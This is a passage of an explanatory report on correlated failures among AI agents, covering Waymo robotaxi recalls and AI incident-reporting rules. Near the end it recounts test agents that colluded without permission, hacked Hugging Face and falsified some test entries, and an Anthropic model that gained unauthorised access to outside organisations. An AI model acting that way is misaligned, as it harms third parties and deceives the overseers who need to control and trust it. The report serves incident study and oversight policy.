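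Some published correlations between models' errors are too high to take at face value. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors in forecasting 568 events, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can be correlated even when forecasters share no false beliefs. For example, two people who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

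*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the most serious objection to all these measurements. Unrelated models can make correlated errors because some questions are harder than others. If two such models are each right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 50 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each, they will both be wrong on 13 per cent of questions, not the 9 per cent that their overall accuracy implies. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.19. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent similarity in two large collections of results disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

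They do not conclude that the models' similarity was an illusion. Researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models miss it, so a misconception shared by every model looks like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed alike, and their resemblance appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models. Kohli avoided part of this problem by using human disagreement to measure difficulty, and found that it explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5 per cent with finer categories. However, people and models may find different questions confusing.

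The distinction matters to a company deciding whether to pay for a second supplier, because a different model can help if the failures come from one model family's misconception, but not if no model can do the task. It makes no difference to someone whose order fails, because all the agents fail at the same difficult point either way.

None of these correlations can be used directly in the calculation for 10,000 agents. The models answered identical questions and were often wrong, whereas working agents do different jobs at different times and, ideally, fail rarely. The correlation could be near 1 for copies of one model that receive the same input, and near 0 for agents doing unrelated jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that evidence of correlated failures between agents in real use is still limited.

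More capable models may also fail so much less often that their similarity matters less. Suppose each agent's daily probability of failure falls from 0.01 to 0.001, while the correlation between agents' failures doubles from 0.05 to 0.1. Among 10,000 agents, the average number of failures falls from 100 a day to 10, and the standard deviation falls from about 220 to 100.

### What shared models do well

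Correlation can help when agents only need to make the same choice. Two agents that choose left or right by separate coin tosses match half the time. If their choices instead have a correlation of ρ, they match with probability (1 + ρ)/2, which is 95 per cent at 0.9 but only 55 per cent at 0.1. A small correlation therefore does more harm than good. If the same correlation of 0.1 applied to failures, it would reduce 10,000 agents to the equivalent of 10 independent ones, while hardly helping two of them pass on a narrow road. Near-identical agents at least share a convention, as the ordinary GPT-3.5 models probably did when they nearly always let the ambulance through.

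Whether agreement is useful also depends on what the agents agree about. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They replaced traders who bought and sold at random with traders run by language models. The price stayed closer to the true value as the number of model traders increased, because they all bought when the price was below that value and sold when it was above it.

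The researchers then gave every model trader the same false commentary, saying that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. Adding model traders now made the price less accurate. With only model traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. The models' orders had always pushed the price in the right direction before, but now did so 68 per cent of the time for one model, 54 per cent for another and 42 per cent for a third.

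The commentary told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily models follow instructions. It still shows why mixing in more agents may not help. In Ross and colleagues' formula for the variance of the agents' average, part of the variance disappears as the population grows, but ρ times a single agent's variance remains. In a separate test of seven models, that remainder was about half of one model's variance.

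Shared models also make some faults quicker to find. In the earlier market with 1 million interactions a day, suppose ten different models share the work equally, and each has its own fault that affects one order in 100,000. Each developer sees one failure a day, so it needs 50 days to collect 50 failures and 5 more to make the repair. The ten faults spoil 550 orders before they are repaired, compared with 100 for one fault in a model that everyone uses. At 100 million interactions a day, the totals are 5,500 and 5,050, so the shared model's advantage is proportionally much smaller. In both cases, 5,000 of those orders are spoiled during the five days of repair, which take as long for one model as for ten.

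### Common causes on the road

Crashes could share causes other than the high crown of old roads. Ice could cause crashes across a whole county in one morning, and every car of one model might have the same weak brake pipe. Such a defect is as widespread as a fault in copied software, and a recall can address all the affected cars.

Brake pipes that share a fault wear at different speeds and burst on different days, so investigators can see a pattern in the early crashes while most of the pipes are still intact. Copies of an AI agent can share both a fault and the event that triggers it, such as a change to a website they all read or, for robotaxis, a power cut that leaves them stopped across a city. The fault may go unnoticed until the trigger occurs and reaches every copy within minutes.

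Sharing a model seems the better choice where the total harm depends only on the number of failures and people can undo them. It becomes dangerous where many failures at once do more harm than the same number spread over several months. If a clinic's staff can rebook 50 patients a day by telephone, they can easily deal with 10 failed bookings a day. A thousand failures on one morning would take them 20 days to fix, and urgent patients cannot wait that long.

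Buying from several companies offers some protection, but there may be few to choose from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80 per cent. If the three had equal shares, two agents picked at random would come from the same one of these companies about 21 per cent of the time. The proposal notes that each company also keeps several families of models with different weaknesses, so its models are less likely to all fail at once.

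### Updating every copy at once

A developer that can update every copy of an agent overnight can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. Developers usually guard against this by releasing an update to a few users first. Suppose a bad update spoils one interaction in 1,000, and the developer notices after 50 failures and needs another hour to withdraw it. With 100 million interactions a day, a full release would reach 50 failures in 43 seconds and cause about 4,200 in total. A release to 1 per cent of users would take 72 minutes to reach 50 failures but cause only about 90 in total.

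Trying a change on a few agents first works for an ordinary fault but not for a new convention. Even if a new rule would be better once everyone followed it, a trial among 1 per cent of agents would go badly because they would conflict with the rest, as a few Swedish drivers would have if they had started keeping right early. A developer could test the rule among agents that deal only with one another, then send every agent both the old and new rules and set a time for them all to switch. If the test missed a flaw, it would affect every agent at once.

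## What happened when robotaxis joined human traffic

A robotaxi is a taxi driven by software, with no human at the wheel. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in 15 American cities. It owns the cars and can update the software in all of them within days. The cars have to follow rules written for human drivers and share the road with people who also rely on unwritten habits. Robotaxis are therefore the closest thing to a direct test of how AI agents cope with existing conventions.

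Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles by the end of July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that autumn, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by NHTSA, the US federal road safety agency. Article 34 bis does not apply in the United States. The states decide which driverless cars may use their roads, and NHTSA deals with defects.

### Crash reports and software recalls

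Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had minor injuries. It told NHTSA about the crash the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened an investigation.

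The order covers crashes, so a robotaxi that hits nothing can break a traffic law many times without triggering a report. NHTSA learned from the media that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped school bus on 22 September 2025. When it opened an investigation on 17 October, its summary listed that one incident and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency thought there had very likely been other incidents, because the cars drove so many miles.

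In the US, a recall is the formal process for fixing a safety defect in a vehicle. The manufacturer files a report on the defect, the vehicles affected and the fix, then usually writes to the owners, who take their cars to a dealer. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it has no outside owners to notify and can finish installing new software before it files the report.

Sometimes a company files a recall before it has a permanent remedy. In spring 2026 Waymo was still developing a repair for one fault, so it restricted driving in bad weather and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA recorded these measures as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the permanent one. If a remedy doesn't seem to have worked, the agency can open a further investigation, called a recall query.

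### Waymo and the school buses

Texas drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but then drove on too early. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. This caused no known trouble at school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car on to make room. The Belgian driver made a similar error in mistaking another driver's caution for hesitation.

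The violations came from combining the new prediction method with an older rule that also seemed sensible. Engineers who tested the new method by itself might have found nothing wrong with it.

| Event | Date | Days since first known violation |
|---|---|---|
| First known violation | 22 September 2025 | 0 |
| NHTSA opens its investigation | 17 October | 25 |
| Waymo decides to send out an urgent fix | 30 October | 38 |
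| All affected cars have the fix | 17 November | 56 |
| Waymo files the recall | 10 December | 79 |
| NHTSA opens a recall query | 6 November 2026 | 410 |

Eight weeks is very fast by the standards of road history, but the fleet was driving two million miles a week. It covered about 16 million miles in that time, more than an average American motorist would drive in a thousand years.

Waymo's own monitoring detected the first school bus violation. The Austin Independent School District separately counted 19 by late November, or about 1.5 a week since the start of the school year. In one case, a car drove past a bus when a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

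Waymo linked only 12 traffic citations to the fault. This is consistent with the schools' figures, because police don't issue a citation for every violation and some violations may have had other causes. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault.

Five of the 19 Austin violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. Waymo only began installing the urgent fix that day and did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars with the old software. Releasing the fix gradually was prudent, but the district could not tell which of the cars passing its buses still had the fault.

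The district had also asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at certain times. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it had done so, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, the day before NHTSA sent a formal list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

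Waymo called the recall voluntary and said it believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Nobody had ordered the recall, but the company knew the regulator was asking about one. Its engineers had found the cause and written the fix without an order. Outside pressure probably did more to get the fault onto the public record than to get it fixed.

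### Violations after the fix

At 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the software: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

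This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Cameras on the bus recorded vehicles that failed to stop.

The November fix could not have prevented this violation. It stopped the software from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over waiting for it, but in January the software did wait, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Both faults led to a car passing a school bus, so fixing one did not end the violations. Human correction depends on people judging a situation well, and in this case a person hundreds of miles away made a worse decision than the software had.

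On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the recall fix was on every car. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The fix may have worked better than that finding suggests, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. If the cars had committed 10 violations a week for nine school weeks before the fix and 3 a week for 33 school weeks after it, there would have been 90 violations before and 99 after. Most would have come after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by 70 per cent. A proper test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped school bus before and after the fix.

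Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can make that comparison. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA did not publish the total number of incidents. The article also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

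### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also had trouble with roadworks. A second recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events in spring 2026. In Phoenix, cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs and into construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

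Seven entries into the construction zone in one day look like a correlated failure, because every car that reached it ran the same software. That software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June every driverless car had the new software, which was better at recognising construction zones and slowed the car when it might be in one. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), citing the later recall documents, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. The June software had therefore not solved the problem, though without the number of freeway miles it is impossible to say whether the rate of incidents had fallen.

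Three of the autumn incidents happened on 5 November, when Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applied only in California, but Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every city where it offered them. It was the second time that year that the company had halted freeway rides in California, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After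 A Series Of Incidents*.

Much like a trading halt on a stock exchange, the ban let the DMV stop further harm within six days of the Route 101 incidents, without first having to find the fault in the software. But passengers lost the service on all freeways, including those without roadworks.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer.

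Like the bystander in Schelling's thought experiment, an officer directing traffic depends on drivers seeing his signals. A human driver who loses sight of the officer for a moment normally assumes that the last signal still applies. Traffic law hardly needs to state this for people, but a developer has to make sure that the software also keeps following the last signal.

### How many cars the recalls covered

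News reports give different numbers of Waymo cars, mostly because each filing covered a different group.

| Filing | Vehicles | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of cars with the fifth-generation system |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Driverless cars that had run the faulty software |
| Construction-zone recall, July 2026 report | 3,871 | Fifth-generation cars able to drive on freeways without a driver |
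| School-bus recall query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Cars covered by NHTSA's review of the fix |
| Two recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Driverless cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system |

The recall query covers 172 fewer cars than the recall under review, perhaps because some had left service. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (2026) mentions a press report that gave 3,871 cars for the November recalls. The summer filing has the same number, so the reporter may have taken it from there. Rivers's figure of 4,488 is more likely to be right because it comes with details from the November documents.

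### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire contributed to a power cut in San Francisco that affected about 130,000 customers. Traffic signals went dark across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and held up the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

When signals fail, drivers in California treat the junction as a four-way stop and take turns. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that they should go. So many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind, and the cars waited in the road for an answer.

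Suppose the assistants can answer 200 requests a minute. At 150 requests a minute, cars get a reply almost immediately. At 400, the queue grows by 200 every minute, and after ten minutes a car that requests help has to wait ten minutes for a reply. A safeguard that works when one car needs help can therefore fail when hundreds need it at once.

In the correlation formula, this is a sharp rise in ρ on a single day. A month of ordinary driving would have revealed little about it, because the cars normally requested help at different times. The shared weakness also lay partly outside the driving software, in an office of human assistants. Two companies using different AI models could still fail together if they relied on the same assistants.

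Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue of requests for help, but the cars will have to make more decisions correctly without it.

### Waymo's crash rate

None of these incidents shows that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. The best evidence on that question comes from a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers. They compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same places and on the same types of road.

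Crashes between vehicles at junctions showed the largest overall reduction. Waymo had 96 per cent fewer of these crashes with a reported injury (95 per cent confidence interval: 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer in which an airbag inflated (76 to 98 per cent). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 types of crash studied.

Waymo employees did the analysis, but they used crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and the paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to measure because people don't report every minor crash to the police, but this underreporting is too small to explain reductions of this size.

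The study covered too few miles to compare deaths. At the 2023 US death rate per mile, we would expect about 0.8 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a good chance of killing nobody. A fleet would have to drive about 217 million miles without a death before chance became an unlikely explanation, at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Rivers notes that in 2026 Waymo was claiming 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

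The study period also ended about seven months before the release that caused the school-bus fault, and an average over past miles cannot guarantee that the next update will be safe. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate, but it makes the stop arm a less reliable signal for the children crossing. Robotaxis can be much safer than people overall and still be worse at keeping some of the conventions that people depend on.

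### Giving way when the car does the steering

Robotaxis might also change how people treat one another on the road. No experiment has tested this with real robotaxis, but Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis studied simpler driving aids in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023). They recruited 300 people online and paired them up. Each person steered a small robot car over the internet, watching through its camera.

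The two cars started at opposite ends of a single road and drove towards each other. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but doing so cut the car's speed by 75 per cent. Each round paid up to 1.50 dollars, with less for a slow arrival and nothing after 30 seconds. Each pair played ten rounds, so the fairest way to avoid a crash was to take turns giving way.

Some pairs had no assistance. Others had cars that braked automatically before a collision, swerved off the road automatically, or did both. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the drivers were taking turns, with 15 pairs in each cell.

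| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 24.7 |
| Automatic braking | 7.3 | 32.0 |
| Automatic steering | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Automatic braking gave people time to work out who should go first. When drivers could not send messages, it raised the share of rounds in which only one driver gave way from 34.6 to 48.6 per cent. Automatic steering reduced that share to 4.7 per cent.

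The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose a driver gets 3 points for a clear run, 2 for swerving and 0 for a crash. If the other driver goes straight, swerving earns 2 instead of 0. With automatic steering, if both drivers go straight, the cars swerve at the last moment and each driver still gets 2. Going straight is then at least as good as swerving whatever the other driver does, so neither driver has a reason to give way.

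Automatic steering thus removed the pressure to form a convention, as skilful dodging did for Hodgson and Knudsen's simulated drivers.

Among pairs in this experiment who could send messages, drivers with automatic steering earned more despite the loss of turn-taking, because they drove faster. They made 65.4 cents a round, compared with 55.8 cents for drivers without assistance. But people were more satisfied with the other driver when that driver had given way to them. Drivers with automatic steering sent at least one message on 15.3 per cent of occasions, compared with 42.3 per cent for those without assistance.

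Shirado and colleagues then switched off the automatic steering halfway through the game for another 15 pairs. These drivers did not start giving way significantly more often, even though they knew it was off. The habit of driving straight ahead seems to have outlasted the system that made it safe. With so few pairs and only five rounds left, the experiment could have missed a modest recovery in giving way, and it cannot show what would happen over months.

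The experiment also differed from most traffic. The same two people met ten times, both had the same assistance, and a crash cost them pennies. On a real road, a driver may never see the other person again, and a robotaxi would face human drivers who have no such system. Those drivers might learn that the robotaxi always brakes, and stop giving way to it. That is a plausible extension of the result, but Shirado and colleagues did not test it.

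### From robotaxis to software agents

The history of repairs is probably the part that applies best to software agents. Waymo had detailed logs, owned every car and could update the whole fleet within two weeks. Even so, cars passed school buses after the first fix, and closed freeway lanes were a problem again about three months after the second. Developers of any AI agent should expect a fault to recur in a different way and keep counting failures after the repair.

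Waymo's low crash rate is much weaker evidence about other agents. A car can usually slow down or stop when a situation is unclear, which prevents many crashes even if it annoys the driver behind. When it is unclear whether a payment has gone through, an agent may do harm by waiting as well as by trying again. Road failures are also easy to see. Bus cameras, police officers and a passing motorist with a phone all recorded Waymo's mistakes, while two agents can mishandle an order without anyone noticing.

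Outsiders can struggle to find the cause of even a well-known crash. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, hit a truck and killed the car's owner, Joshua Brown. Florida's highway patrol blamed the truck driver, and NHTSA later found Brown at fault too. According to *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the NTSB's staff could tell from the data that the system had not detected the truck, but not why. The essay, written about two years later, warned of a "privatization of learning", in which each company improves its own system and keeps the lessons to itself.

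Waymo could diagnose the school-bus fault because the faulty decision was in its own software. The bus driver had only stopped the bus and put out the stop arm. If a failure comes from how two companies' agents interact, each company may find that its own agent behaved as designed, and neither can fix the interaction alone.

Robotaxis have provided little evidence about that problem because they mostly encounter people, whose patience makes some of the mismatch harder to see. Rival companies' robotaxis already share streets in some cities, but Waymo's recalls concern buses, cones and police officers, not other companies' robotaxis.

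Records of those meetings between rival robotaxis would be more useful for judging how AI agents deal with each other than another million miles among human drivers. They would still overstate how well other software agents would manage, because both cars are taught the same traffic code, while a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may have no rules in common.

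## Who records failures between AI agents and who can write common rules

When two cars collide, the wreckage is visible. The police can trace both owners through their number plates, and an officer with no stake in the outcome writes one report covering both vehicles. The two insurers then dispute who should pay, and each keeps a file. When a buyer's agent and a seller's agent mishandle an order, the only visible sign may be an extra parcel on a doorstep, and each company has only its own agent's log.

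The 1966 Acts brought the federal government into car safety, and in 1975 NHTSA started a national census of fatal crashes, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. It covers every crash on a public road that kills somebody within 30 days. Staff in each state combine the police report with licence and registration records, death certificates and details of the road, and enter the result in a standard format. Nobody first has to decide who was at fault or whether the crash was important enough to record.

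A census of crashes can reveal a pattern when each police force sees too few cases to notice it. If a faulty part causes one fatal crash a year in each of 30 states, the census records 30 similar crashes a year.

AI agents have nothing like this in late 2026. A death is also an unusually clear criterion for what to count. For agents that shop or make bookings, the nearest equivalent may be a reversed payment, which a bank records whatever the cause. A card company deals with many sellers, so it might spot a run of double orders before either agent's developer did. But it would know only that customers got their money back, not what the agents had sent each other. Insurers could get some of that missing information if they covered agents on a large scale, because they could ask for both agents' logs before paying a claim.

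### A number plate for an agent

An agent identifier is a label that an AI agent attaches to its messages so that others can tell who built it and who is responsible for it. Suppose ten developers' agents trade equally with one another, and one in 1,000 orders between developer A's agents and developer B's agents fails. A deals with nine other developers, so it sees one such failure in every 9,000 outside orders. These failures look like scattered accidents unless A logs the identifier of the agent on the other side of each order. Its engineers can then sort the failures by developer and find that every one involves B. Clerks in the 1920s similarly filed accident reports by street for engineers looking for dangerous corners.

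The label would also have to include the model's version, but it need not identify the customer to every shop. Only the authorities can look up a number plate in the register to find the car's owner. A similar register for agents would protect customers' privacy, but somebody would have to run it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by 2 April 2026 on a concept paper about agent identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026) set out principles for such systems. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official who wants agents to have "birth certificates", said in August that government agencies lacked a unified way to establish an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for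 AI Agents*, 2026).

An identifier is of little use without an activity log, which records what the agent received and did. Developers already keep logs, but an investigator would need to match two companies' logs of the same exchange. To make that possible, both logs would need a shared reference number and a time for each action, much as a police report records both drivers on one form.

### What companies have to report

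The table lists the main reporting schemes. The last column shows whether each would cover a case where agents from two developers cause a double delivery.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | How fast | Double delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models (applies now) | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Within 15 days, sooner after a death | No |
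| California's Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent | No |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who chooses to | Harm or near-harm involving AI | No deadline | Only if somebody submits it |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. An error that sends a customer a second parcel does not meet this definition, even if it happens a million times.

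European lawmakers agreed to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, which are those used in fields such as hiring, credit and medicine. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists record-keeping and incident reporting among these duties, which would have begun in August 2026. Another law firm, VdA, gives the final dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The news site Forkast attributes the delay mainly to a lack of supervisors. In June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities to oversee the EU's AI Act.

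The same amendment gives the AI Office sole supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An agent that a shop builds on another company's model would normally come under a national authority. If a failure involved both a large developer's agent and the shop's agent, the two offices could each receive one side's account.

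California's law applies to very few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to count as frontier developers. Frontier developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California State Assembly's bill analysis adds that they must tell law enforcement about an imminent threat within 24 hours. According to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack, a report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents.

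A developer therefore has to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report, a judgement the crash census doesn't require. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised annual summaries, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. These may show what kinds of incident occurred, but they probably won't let anyone work out which two companies' agents keep clashing. The crash census, by contrast, gives the make and model of every vehicle.

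New York and Illinois have also passed laws that deal with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

An incident in July 2026 was difficult to handle under both the Californian and the European rules. Agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without permission and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. California said that the incident did not meet its reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the statute, a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures somebody. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the incident, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

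The European rule has a different gap. Article 55 applies once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). According to Hennis's *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), OpenAI filed a report anyway.

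The AI Office then sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month.

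In the United States, three federal bodies responded to such incidents with voluntary guidance in October. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends that organisations that train or test advanced agents keep evidence, tell the people affected, notify the government and publish what they can. It also covers near-misses, which a crash census leaves out. However, it defines an incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's controls. This definition may exclude a double delivery, because both agents may have done exactly what their operators wanted.

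Voluntary databases have the widest definitions and the least reliable coverage. The editors of the AI Incident Database, which has collected cases since 2020, work largely from news coverage. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that also finds incidents by scanning the news. Journalists write about a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus, but rarely about an AI agent that orders printer paper twice. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these databases, because they don't count the exchanges that went well.

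### METR's six days at OpenAI

In the July incident, agents from one developer cooperated when the developer had meant them to work separately. This was not a failure to coordinate, but it is relevant here because outsiders investigated it.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the inquiry. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and published their findings on 26 August, about six weeks after the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

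About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents' written reasoning suggested that most were trying to find out how their test was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

Some of the agents' habits were conventions in the ordinary sense. The agents started their messages with the same two letters, apparently to put them at the top of their usual tool's listing, which was in reverse alphabetical order. They also used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared projects. These habits spread within days, much faster than any road convention, although nearly all the agents ran on one of two models from the same company.

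The inquiry explained what the agents did better than why they tended to do it. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

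The evidence had weaknesses. The investigators could not run the model that did most of the work, and they had to reconstruct the time of each action because the transcripts did not give it. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some entries, always in small tests that were easy to spot. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on other AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

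The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin, can demand evidence and choose its own questions. METR could investigate only by invitation. Wijk and colleagues admit they knew, while drafting and editing, that they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI gave them more data when they asked, but a company with more to hide might not have invited anyone.

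OpenAI also had warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the open internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop, The Next Web reports. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". According to Fortune (2026), the company did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Better logs alone would not have been enough, because nobody drew the right conclusion in time from the records that existed.

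METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to make companies publish what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. An inquiry into a failure between two developers' agents would need even more cooperation, because both companies would have to open their logs and each would have a reason to steer investigators toward the other.

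### Message formats and rules of the road

Somebody also has to write rules that rival companies will follow. The obvious candidates are the organizations that maintain agent protocols, the technical standards that let programs exchange messages.

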